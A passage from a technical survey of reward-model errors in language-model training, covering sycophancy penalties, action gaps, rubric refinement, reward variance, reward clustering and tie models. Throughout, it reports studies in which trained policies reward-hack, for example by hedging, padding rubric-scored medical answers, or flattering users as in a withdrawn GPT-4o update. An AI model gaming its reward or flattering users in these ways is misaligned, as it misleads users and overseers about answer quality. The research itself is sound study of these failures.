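λ = β × log(average of exp(score/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(score/β) over correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.2. The researchers prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the original, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of training. It doesn't change the relative odds among agreeing answers or among correcting ones.

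The correction keeps sycophancy at its original level on these prompts but does not reduce it. Developers would also need to identify which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers agree with them, and a policy could learn to exploit their mistakes. The researchers did not test the correction, though they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

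### Several changes at once

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but were harmful in combination. Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that blame such failures on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

The exponential formula gives one way this can happen. Score bonuses add up, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and five changes to the reward each add 0.05 to the score of a flattering answer. At β = 0.1, any one of these changes alone would raise the share to about 8%, and all five together would raise it to about 39%. Developers who tested each change separately might accept a three-percentage-point increase for other benefits, and would see the larger effect only by testing the combined update.

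## When is a wrong choice between near-equal options harmless?

Picking the worse of two options loses only the difference between them, and measurement errors cause wrong picks mostly when that difference is small. The expected loss from a single choice is therefore low. This reasoning applies only if the comparison covers everything that matters and the choice doesn't affect later ones.

### Why the loss stays small

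Suppose the error in the measured gap between two options is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the optimizer always picks the option with the higher score.

| True gap | Chance of picking the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

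The average loss never exceeds about 0.17. Mistakes are most common in the closest pairs, but each one causes little loss. The average loss is largest when the gap between the options is nearly as large as the error.

*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) applies this reasoning to agents, programs that take one action after another. Many agents estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it, and take the action with the highest estimate. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. If no estimate is off by more than ε, an agent with two actions can pick the wrong one only when the gap is at most 2ε, so a wrong pick loses at most 2ε.

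The average loss also depends on how often small gaps occur. Farahmand assumes that the share of situations with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, where c and ζ depend on the task. The average loss per decision is then at most

2ε × c × (2ε)^ζ

If gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both c and ζ are 1 and the limit is 4ε², so halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter. In Farahmand's simulation of a walk along a chain of 500 positions, the loss was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85, so an error ten times smaller makes the loss about 70 times smaller. This helps explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off.

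*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) treats the choice of action as a classification problem. It weights each mistake by the action gap, which is the difference in value between the actions, so confusing two near-equal actions adds little to the training loss.

### When finding the better option costs too much

Statisticians met this problem when they compared crops and medical treatments. No fixed number of measurements can guarantee a 95% chance of finding the best option if the runner-up may be arbitrarily close. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, showed how to choose the number of measurements once the experimenter specifies which differences matter. The smallest difference worth detecting, δ, defines the indifference zone: the experimenter doesn't mind which option wins if they are closer than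 that. According to Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, Bechhofer's procedure requires

measurements per option = 2h²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one measurement, and h depends on the number of options and the required confidence. For two options and 95% confidence, h is 1.645.

The table applies the formula to two options that differ by exactly δ, with σ equal to 1 and each measurement counted as a loss of 0.001 in the same units as quality. Measuring raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 95%, so the average gain per use is 0.45 × δ.

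| Difference δ | Measurements in total | Gain per use | Uses needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 0.225 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,084 | 0.045 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 108,222 | 0.0045 | about 24,000 |

When the difference between two options is ten times smaller, detecting it takes a hundred times as many measurements, and each use of the better option gains a tenth as much. The choice must therefore apply a thousand times as often to justify the measuring. For a one-off choice between options 0.01 apart, tossing a coin is far better than measuring.

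*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) shows that even methods that choose what to measure next and when to stop need a number of measurements that grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between the two options' averages. If the experimenter knows the two possible averages but not which option has which, stopping early can cut the number of measurements to about a quarter. If the averages are unknown, as they usually are, this saving disappears for normally distributed measurements when the required confidence is very high.

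With more than two options, *Open Problem* (2016) gives a lower limit, due to Mannor and Tsitsiklis, on the number of samples needed to identify the best one. The limit is proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior options, where the gap is how far an option trails the best. If three options trail by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the sum is 4 + 4 + 10,000, so nearly all the sampling goes into ruling out the third, which is almost as good as the best. When the top options tie exactly, Kaufmann and colleagues note that the goal has to change to finding any option within a set tolerance of the best.

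Hong and colleagues report that some procedures reliably find the best option when it leads by the tolerance δ, but don't guarantee a choice within δ of the best when several options are close. Bechhofer's original procedure guarantees both.

### Noisy values in learning agents

Q-learning is a standard way to train agents that estimate action values. After each action, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value toward the reward plus the highest estimated value among the next available actions, usually discounted slightly for delay. Using the maximum causes problems when those next actions are equally good.

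Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a case of the optimizer's curse. If m actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates average to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. The excess is usually larger. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, it averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

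Choosing among the tied actions still loses nothing, but the inflated value can distort an earlier choice. Suppose one door leads to a room with ten actions, all worth 0, whose estimates have errors of this kind. Another door leads to a room with one action, which the agent correctly values at 0.5. The agent picks the first door 94% of the time, losing 0.5 each time. A wrong choice in a near-tie is therefore harmless only if nobody uses the winner's estimated value to make another decision.

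Van Hasselt and colleagues found such overestimates when DQN, an agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network, played Atari games. In some games, its scores dropped when the overestimates began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one copy of the network to pick the next action and an older copy to estimate its value. This made the estimates more accurate and raised scores in several games.

The two copies still share some errors, because one is an earlier version of the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two sets of value estimates, each evaluating the actions the other picks. The resulting agent overestimated less than Double DQN and did better in 47 of 57 games. The paper also changed other training settings, so the improvement may not come entirely from the reduced bias.

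Agents also switch between actions far more often than researchers had expected. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single training update changed the top-rated action in about 9% of situations on average for one kind of agent playing Atari games, and about 6% for another. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000. At a rate of 10% per update, 10 million updates would change the top-rated action in an average situation a million times.

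Late in training, about 5% of top-rated actions still changed with each update, although performance had stopped changing. This suggests that most late switches had little effect on performance. Several actions often work equally well, such as moving up and then left instead of left and then up. However, most switches were not between actions known to have identical effects.

Policy churn is only partly comparable to errors in a reward model. The top-rated action changes so often that a poor choice may last only a few updates, whereas a reward model's errors stay fixed throughout training.

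### Chess programs with many winning moves

In chess endgames with few pieces, the true quality of each move is known exactly, because databases called tablebases list the result of every position under perfect play. Moves that preserve a forced win are equally good by that standard. A program that estimates only the chance of winning gives them about the same score, even if one leads to checkmate in five moves and another in fifty, so it may shuffle its pieces for a long time in a won position.

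Users of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, have complained about how it plays when it has many ways to win. According to a post in the forum thread *Endgame analysis*, it may then miss the best move, and can even fail to win. In another thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user proposed picking at random among moves with equal winning chances. That would break up a fixed pattern of play, but the program would still make progress only by luck.

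Leela's developers added a second criterion instead. Haque (2021) describes the program's "moves left head", an extra output that predicts how much longer the game will last and can be used to favour the quicker of two equally safe wins. The Go program KataGo similarly takes into account both the chance of winning and the margin in points.

A delay is harmless if the program never makes a mistake. If it has a 0.1% chance of throwing away the win on each move, ten extra moves lower its winning chances by about 1%, and a hundred lower them by almost 10%. Chess also allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Moves that tie when considered individually can therefore differ in value once the program's later play is included.

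### Where the argument fails

The regret argument counts only the chooser's loss, but a repeated bias can harm other people. If an employer is choosing between a man and a woman who are equally qualified, either choice is as good for the employer. But if a million employers make this choice with software that always favours the man, women get none of the million jobs, whereas random choices would give them about half.

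Repeating the same choice can make equal options unequal. Suppose two roads to a stadium are equally fast when drivers split evenly between them. A navigation app that rates one road as one second faster could send every driver down it and cause a traffic jam, even though each recommendation would be harmless by itself.

Options can also tie on the score but differ in something it doesn't measure. For example, two computer programs may pass all the same tests even though one would let an attacker steal users' passwords. The loss from a wrong choice is limited by the gap in true quality, so tied scores don't guarantee a small loss.

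Small losses can add up when an agent makes many choices in a row. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Eating brings an immediate reward but has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state. In this example, eating once and then abstaining is worse than never eating by a small amount ε. Eating at every opportunity loses ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that determines how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the loss is about twice ε. It grows no further because the agent soon lands in the bad state. An agent that lost ε at every step forever would lose ε/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε.

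The same paper includes a simulated bicycle ride to a goal one kilometre away. The agent acts every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically takes at least 50,000 steps, so each action has little effect. After limited training, the standard method produced riders that circled the goal forever. Bellemare and colleagues changed the training rule to lower the estimated values of inferior actions. This widens the action gap, so small errors are less likely to reverse the ranking. Their riders needed less training to reach the goal. On 60 Atari games, a related method scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 and significantly lower on one.

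Widening the gap between action values makes it harder for errors to overturn a correct ranking, but it can also entrench a wrong one. According to *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), widening the gap when the agent currently ranks the wrong action first can increase the performance loss and slow down learning.

A choice that can't be undone may lose more than it seems to. Suppose a city values demolishing an old building at 10. Keeping it is equally likely to be worth 8 or 12, and an inspection next year will show which. The two options look tied because keeping the building is also worth 10 on average. But if the city waits for the inspection, it can keep the building if it is worth 12 and demolish it otherwise, for an average of 11. Demolishing now loses 1 because the city can no longer act on the inspection's result.

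Finally, switching between near-equal actions can be useful. Schaul and colleagues found that policy churn, meaning frequent changes in an agent's top-rated action, helps agents explore by leading them to try different things. Many agents learned well without deliberate random actions, but when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, performance collapsed in most of the games tested. Always taking the same one of several near-equal actions can therefore prevent an agent from discovering a better one.

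Variety also matters when a user wants several suggestions. If each of five shop names independently has a 30% chance of pleasing the owner, a list of all five has an 83% chance of including at least one the owner likes. Mode collapse can produce a list that repeats one name five times, which lowers the chance to 30% even though that name is as good as the others.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful reward errors

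Errors between answers of different quality aren't always harmful either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the growth of true quality during policy-gradient training. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's average.

Their theory covers a simplified policy trained on a single prompt, with exact updates and no KL penalty. In its simplest version, each answer has its own logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the other answers, and training on one answer doesn't directly affect the others. As in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which favours common answers.

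Two kinds of error are usually harmless:

- An answer has the wrong reward, but that reward is below the policy's initial average. The answer generally doesn't gain probability, so the exact value hardly matters unless it is actually the best answer.
- The policy almost never gives the answer, so the error barely affects training, though it can still matter in best-of-n.

The guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly as training continues. In the simplest version of the theory, the guarantee covers only answers whose initial probability is below a limit, and each additional unit of training time divides that limit by about 22,000.

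An error is helpful if it steers the policy away from a mediocre answer that would delay progress. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones 79% of the time. The correct rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues use in a simulation. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's advantage is 1.62 and the mediocre answer's is 1.42. Each answer's logit initially grows at a rate given by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer's logit therefore grows more than 17 times as fast, even though its reward is lower.

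If the mediocre answer wrongly gets −1, its logit falls slightly and the best answer's logit grows. In the simulations, the policy trained on correct rewards first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled, while the one trained on the wrong reward moved directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The error speeds up training, but it doesn't raise the highest quality the policy could reach.

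An error is harmful when a bad answer gets the highest reward. A bad answer can also slow training if it gets a middling reward and is more common than the best answer. The classification depends only on true quality, so a swap between two equally good answers counts as harmless even if one of them disappears.

To test whether the theory helps with real reward models, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores ranking errors when all the inferior answers score below the policy's average. The new version was usually better at predicting which reward models would improve the language model most. However, its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings both measures correlated negatively with it. The classification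 therefore explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

They also tested partial credit, with prompts that set two constraints on each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the difference in initial difficulty doesn't alone determine which reward is better.

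## Should reward models draw finer or coarser distinctions?

Researchers disagree about how finely a reward model should distinguish between answers that are close in quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, want it to separate excellent answers from merely great ones. Viswanathan and colleagues group similar scores together so that the model no longer separates equally good answers. Both groups aim to prevent reward hacking, and both report better policies.

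### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang and colleagues start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β). They describe an answer's true quality by its rank among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the learned scores are the same numbers, possibly assigned to the wrong answers. With scores u spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trained policy's quality is then

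average quality = average of (true rank of the answer scored u × exp(u/β)) / average of exp(u/β)

The exponential puts most of the weight on high scores. At β = 0.1, the trained policy samples an answer from the top 10% of scores 63% of the time, and one from the bottom 10% less than 0.01% of the time. Shuffling the scores doesn't change the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so the formula compares policies that are equally far from the reference.

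The paper simulates reward models that rank the top or bottom fraction of answers in reverse. The table applies the formula to several such errors. In the last row, which is not one of the paper's cases, the best answers get the lowest scores and the worst answers get the highest.

| Error in the scores | Quality at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bottom 10% in reverse order | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
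| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Top 10% and bottom 10% exchanged | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Under strong optimization, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly does as well as a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region.

They also write that the win rate collapses when those scores are wrong, but reversing the order of the top 10% of answers lowers it fairly little. Even in the limit of strong optimization, the policy's answers are better than 90% of the original ones. The win rate collapses only if the reward model reverses the order of a large fraction of the answers or gives bad answers top scores, as in the last row.

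The theorem can't show whether small differences are worth scoring. It measures quality by rank, so it treats the step from the 90th to the 99th percentile as equally large whether or not a reader would notice any improvement. It also assumes that the learned score is a function of true quality, so equally good answers always get equal scores. This rules out the oversensitivity that concerns Viswanathan and colleagues.

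### Refining a rubric with two great answers

A model in training rarely produces excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. An ordinary reward model trained on such answers may learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing. The researchers therefore use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. They build each rubric in four steps:

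1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A checking model scores a pool of answers with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or sharpens criteria accordingly.
4. The process returns to step 2 with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two great answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two answers did.

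The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" ones from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The diverse set came from a wider range of strong models.

| Training | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
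| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |
| Imitation of great answers, without a rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |

Refining the rubrics helped in all three domains. But in the general domain, simple imitation beat the initial rubric, and the best rubric beat imitation by only 3.8 points. The same model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the results. This was meant to avoid a mismatch between the two roles, but some of the gain may reflect GPT-4.1's own preferences. More independent evidence comes from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, where refinement raised the score from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer health and finance runs, models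 trained with initial rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer.

The researchers also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's direct preference between two strong answers. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 47.9% with the diverse great pairs. Both figures are below 50% partly because the researchers counted every tied score as wrong. This also makes the gain hard to interpret, because breaking ties at random in 15% of the pairs would by itself add 7.5 points.

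*RuACT* (2026) tests more directly whether finer criteria capture real differences. In GRPO, a criterion that every sampled answer meets has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score. This happened in 36% of the observations in one medical training run. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that the problem can grow during training, because a fixed rubric separates fewer answers as the policy improves.

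*RuACT* splits such criteria into finer ones that only some of the answers meet. This raised the rewards' agreement with an independent AI judge of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffled versions of the finer criteria created differences in reward about as often, but lowered agreement to 53.6%. Breaking ties therefore helped only when the new distinctions matched differences in quality.

### Why a reward needs variance

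Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason to separate answers in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reward variance is the variance of the learned score over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt. Policy-gradient training has little to work with if all the likely answers score about the same. The paper proves that the time needed to raise true quality by a set amount is at least proportional to

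(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. This can happen even when a reward model ranks every answer correctly, because the gaps between its scores can still be tiny.

In the main experiment, the reward model ArmoRM stood in for true quality. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards. One kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the gaps between scores, which gave it a variance of 0.11. Five learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate ones.

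After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94, though both figures come from only a handful of rewards. The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned rewards than under ArmoRM itself, and sometimes fell.

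How much low score variance slows training depends on the algorithm. These runs used RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their scores. GRPO does, which would cancel any uniform compression of a group's scores, so low variance doesn't necessarily slow it down in the same way. But the division also enlarges differences that are mostly error, as the experiments with near-identical images showed.

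### Pairs that look alike

Standard Bradley-Terry training may neglect fine distinctions between similar texts, according to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning by Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), *When Distance Distracts*. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its representation, and a final layer computes the score from that list. For this layer, the size of the update from one labelled pair is

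(1 − predicted probability of the preferred answer) × distance between the two representations

How much a pair of answers changes the reward model's final layer depends on the prediction error and the distance between the answers' representations. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 40% chance in each of two pairs, so the error is 0.6 in both. If the representations are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the first pair changes the final layer ten times as much. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug may have very close representations, so training corrects the reward model only weakly when it prefers the buggy one.

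The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's training loss by the recent average distance divided by that pair's distance. In tests with two base models and two datasets, it raised accuracy on *RewardBench* by 1.2 to 1.7 points overall and by 3 to 8 points on reasoning. In a test with one of the base models, best-of-n also selected better answers with NormBT, as judged by a larger reward model.

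Two answers can have close representations and still differ greatly in quality, as the two programs do. Equally good answers may also look quite different, such as a recommendation of coffee and one of tea. NormBT could do harm when two answers are similar and equally good, because it would give more weight to an arbitrary label. Xie and colleagues assume that close pairs in well-curated data usually have a meaningful winner.

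The gains were about as large on a mixed collection of public feedback as on a curated dataset, so arbitrary labels did not cancel the benefit. In one comparison, NormBT also raised the score on the Ties test from 11.2% to 14.8%. Both scores are very low, but NormBT's extra emphasis on similar pairs did not hurt performance here.

### Reward clustering

Viswanathan and colleagues propose reward clustering, which makes an existing reward model coarser without retraining it. For each group of answers to a prompt, it works as follows:

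1. The reward model scores every answer.
2. It then scores each answer four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's internal values. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of uncertainty.
3. For each pair of answers, the algorithm treats both scores as uncertain quantities with normal distributions and calculates the probability that they lie within a distance Δ of each other.
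4. It merges answers into clusters, but only if this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in the cluster.
5. It orders the clusters by average score and gives each answer the rank of its cluster as its reward.

Clustering fixes some of the errors in Skywork V1's Wimbledon scores but not others. Suppose every score has an uncertainty of 2 points. With the researchers' settings for this model (Δ = 10 and a threshold of 80%), two answers can share a cluster if their scores are less than about 7.6 points apart. Novak Djokovic (−1.3), Barbora Strýcová (−1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2) then form one cluster, so the women's doubles partners get equal rewards. Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4) and Robert Farah (−19.3), the men's doubles champions, fall in a lower cluster with the two wrong answers, Jack Sock (−18.8) and Martina Hingis (−21.9). Clustering removes errors that are small compared with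 the cluster width, but it leaves large ones and can erase correct distinctions, such as Cabal's small lead over Sock.

The Ties prompts show the same trade-off. In the table, discriminative ability is the chance that the better answer scores higher, and specificity is the chance that equal answers count as tied.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
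|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for all four models, although a developer may care more about one than the other. With GRM, the share of prompts on which every right answer outscored every wrong one fell from 83% to 35%. Averaging the dropout scores without clustering brought no improvement, so the gain in specificity came from the clustering.

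The cluster width matters a lot, and the researchers chose it for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts. The uncertainty estimate is also rough, because developers usually train reward models without dropout. In GRPO, a small gap that crosses a cluster boundary still becomes a full step in reward. But if all the answers fall in one cluster, the group produces no reward-based update, which is the right result for a true tie.

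### Training with clustered rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested clustering in their hedging experiment. They used two reward models, one with 20% of its training pairs rewarding only hedging and the other with 10%. In both cases, the policy trained on raw scores became less correct late in training, but the decline was less severe at 10%. Clustering allowed a little more hedging and preserved correctness at both levels. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler method, worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%. Because the hedging bonus was a consistent bias, the experiment shows that clustering can suppress bias as well as noise, provided the bias is small compared with real differences in quality.

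In the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four ordinary reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, repeating each run with three seeds. They compared raw and clustered rewards on instruction following (IFEval), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH), making 24 comparisons in total. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties.

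One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs. But if clustering made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all ten clear results would favour it only about once in 1,000 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on all three tests.

The MATH results show what the count leaves out. The model solved 47.2% of these problems before training.

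| Reward model | Raw → clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw → clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% → 49.6% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% → 45.9% | 48.5% → 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% → 38.0% | 20.8% → 45.1% |

The drop from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 counts as a tie because the three clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3 points. Two runs near 50% and one near zero would give roughly this mean and standard deviation. In the failed run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure, but it did not prevent it.

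Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, mainly by reducing how much training worsened the model. Both ArmoRM policies trained with clustering still did worse than the untrained model. A developer with a good reward model should therefore expect a much smaller benefit, and training would take about 15% longer.

All these results come from one base model and one training algorithm. The three tests have answers that a program can check, which fits the assumption that quality comes in steps. Half of the training prompts came from real conversations, but the researchers did not test how well the policies converse.

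*Echo-N1* (2025) offers some support for coarser rewards in empathetic dialogue, a task without checkable answers. With a reward model that outputs a single score, discrete rewards gave better results than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking. In mathematics, *Cooper* (2025) found that continuous learned scores did slightly better than the same scores reduced to 0 or 1, though the reduced scores still gave an average accuracy of 57.9%, against 54.9% for the baseline.

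Coarse rewards are a bigger disadvantage when a program can measure quality exactly. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Some runs based the reward on the exact overlap between each box and the correct one, and others only on whether the overlap passed 50% or 75%. All did equally well on the loosest test, but the pass-or-fail versions fell behind when the test required more overlap than their training threshold. Sampling more boxes did not close the gap. The runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of it, but a model can't learn the difference between a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one if both earn the same reward.

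### Which small differences are real?

Viswanathan and colleagues respond to the argument for reward variance by saying that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Suppose a policy produces two right answers and two wrong ones. One reward model scores both right answers 1 and both wrong answers 0. Another scores one right answer and one wrong answer 1, and the other two 0. The variance is 0.25 in both cases, but only the first reward model trains the policy to give right answers.

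The case for finer rewards is compatible with this reply. Razin and colleagues found that variance and accuracy together predicted improvement better than variance alone, and the shuffled criteria in *RuACT* did harm. Rubric scores are also fairly coarse. Ten criteria of equal weight allow only 11 different scores, so many answers will tie unless someone finds a reason to separate them. Both sides can accept that differences in reward help only when the answers differ in quality. They disagree about how many of the small reward differences seen in practice reflect real differences in quality.

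Repeating a judgment can help to answer this when an AI judge's verdicts vary from one attempt to the next. *RAR^2* (2026) has a judge apply each criterion to each answer several times. For pass-or-fail verdicts, where q is the chance that an answer passes,

variance of verdicts = variance of q between answers + average of q × (1 − q)

The first part of the variance comes from stable differences between answers, and the second comes from noise in the judge. If half of the answers always pass and half always fail, all the variance comes from stable differences, whereas if every answer passes half the time, all of it is noise. With one verdict per answer, the variance is 0.25 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated verdicts on the same answers.

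Averaging also makes small real differences easier to use. If stable differences account for 20% of the variance in single verdicts, they account for 56% of the variance in averages of five. *RAR^2* keeps a criterion only if stable differences probably account for at least half the variance in the averages. Unstable criteria supplied more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Compared with averaging repeated verdicts on every criterion, filtering out the unstable ones raised the average score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a small model and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a larger one.

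This test doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which makes the same errors every time, although dropout or training with different seeds can reveal some of them. A stable judgment can also be wrong. When the judge in *RAR^2* always chose its most probable output, its verdicts became more consistent, but their agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a more serious case in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical questions, using detailed rubrics and a strong checking model. Three leading AI judges compared its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About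 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Adding more criteria of the same kind could make this problem worse, although these rubrics did not come from Zhang and colleagues' refinement process.

The loss from ignoring a small difference depends on its size relative to the scoring error. If that error is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1, picking the higher score gains only 0.004 on average over tossing a coin when the true gap is 0.1, but 0.34 when the gap is 1. Treating gaps well below the size of the error as ties gives up very little and prevents a small bias from deciding those cases. Treating larger gaps as ties discards useful information. Measuring quality more accurately makes it safe to draw finer distinctions.

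## Can training on ties stop irrelevant features from deciding?

Training on ties can greatly reduce the influence of irrelevant features, at least in small experiments where researchers know which options are equally good. The method adds pairs of equally good answers to the comparison data so that the reward model learns to favour neither. This happens earlier than reward clustering, which merges similar scores from a finished reward model.

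### Statistical models that allow a tie

The Bradley-Terry formula divides all the probability between a win for A and a win for B. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended it to leave some probability for a tie. In both models, d is the score of A minus the score of B, and ν controls how common ties are.

Rao-Kupper:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(−d))

probability that B wins = 1 / (1 + ν × exp(d))

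probability of a tie = 1 − the sum of these two

Davidson:

probability that A wins = exp(d/2) / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

probability of a tie = 2ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν)

Rao and Kupper add a threshold of perception to Bradley-Terry. A rater perceives the gap between two options' scores with random error, and declares a tie unless the perceived gap exceeds log ν. Davidson instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which keeps the odds between a win for A and a win for B the same as in Bradley-Terry.

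The table uses ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so two equal answers tie half the time in both models.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry: better answer wins | Rao-Kupper: better wins / tie / worse wins | Davidson: better wins / tie / worse wins |
|---|---|---|---|
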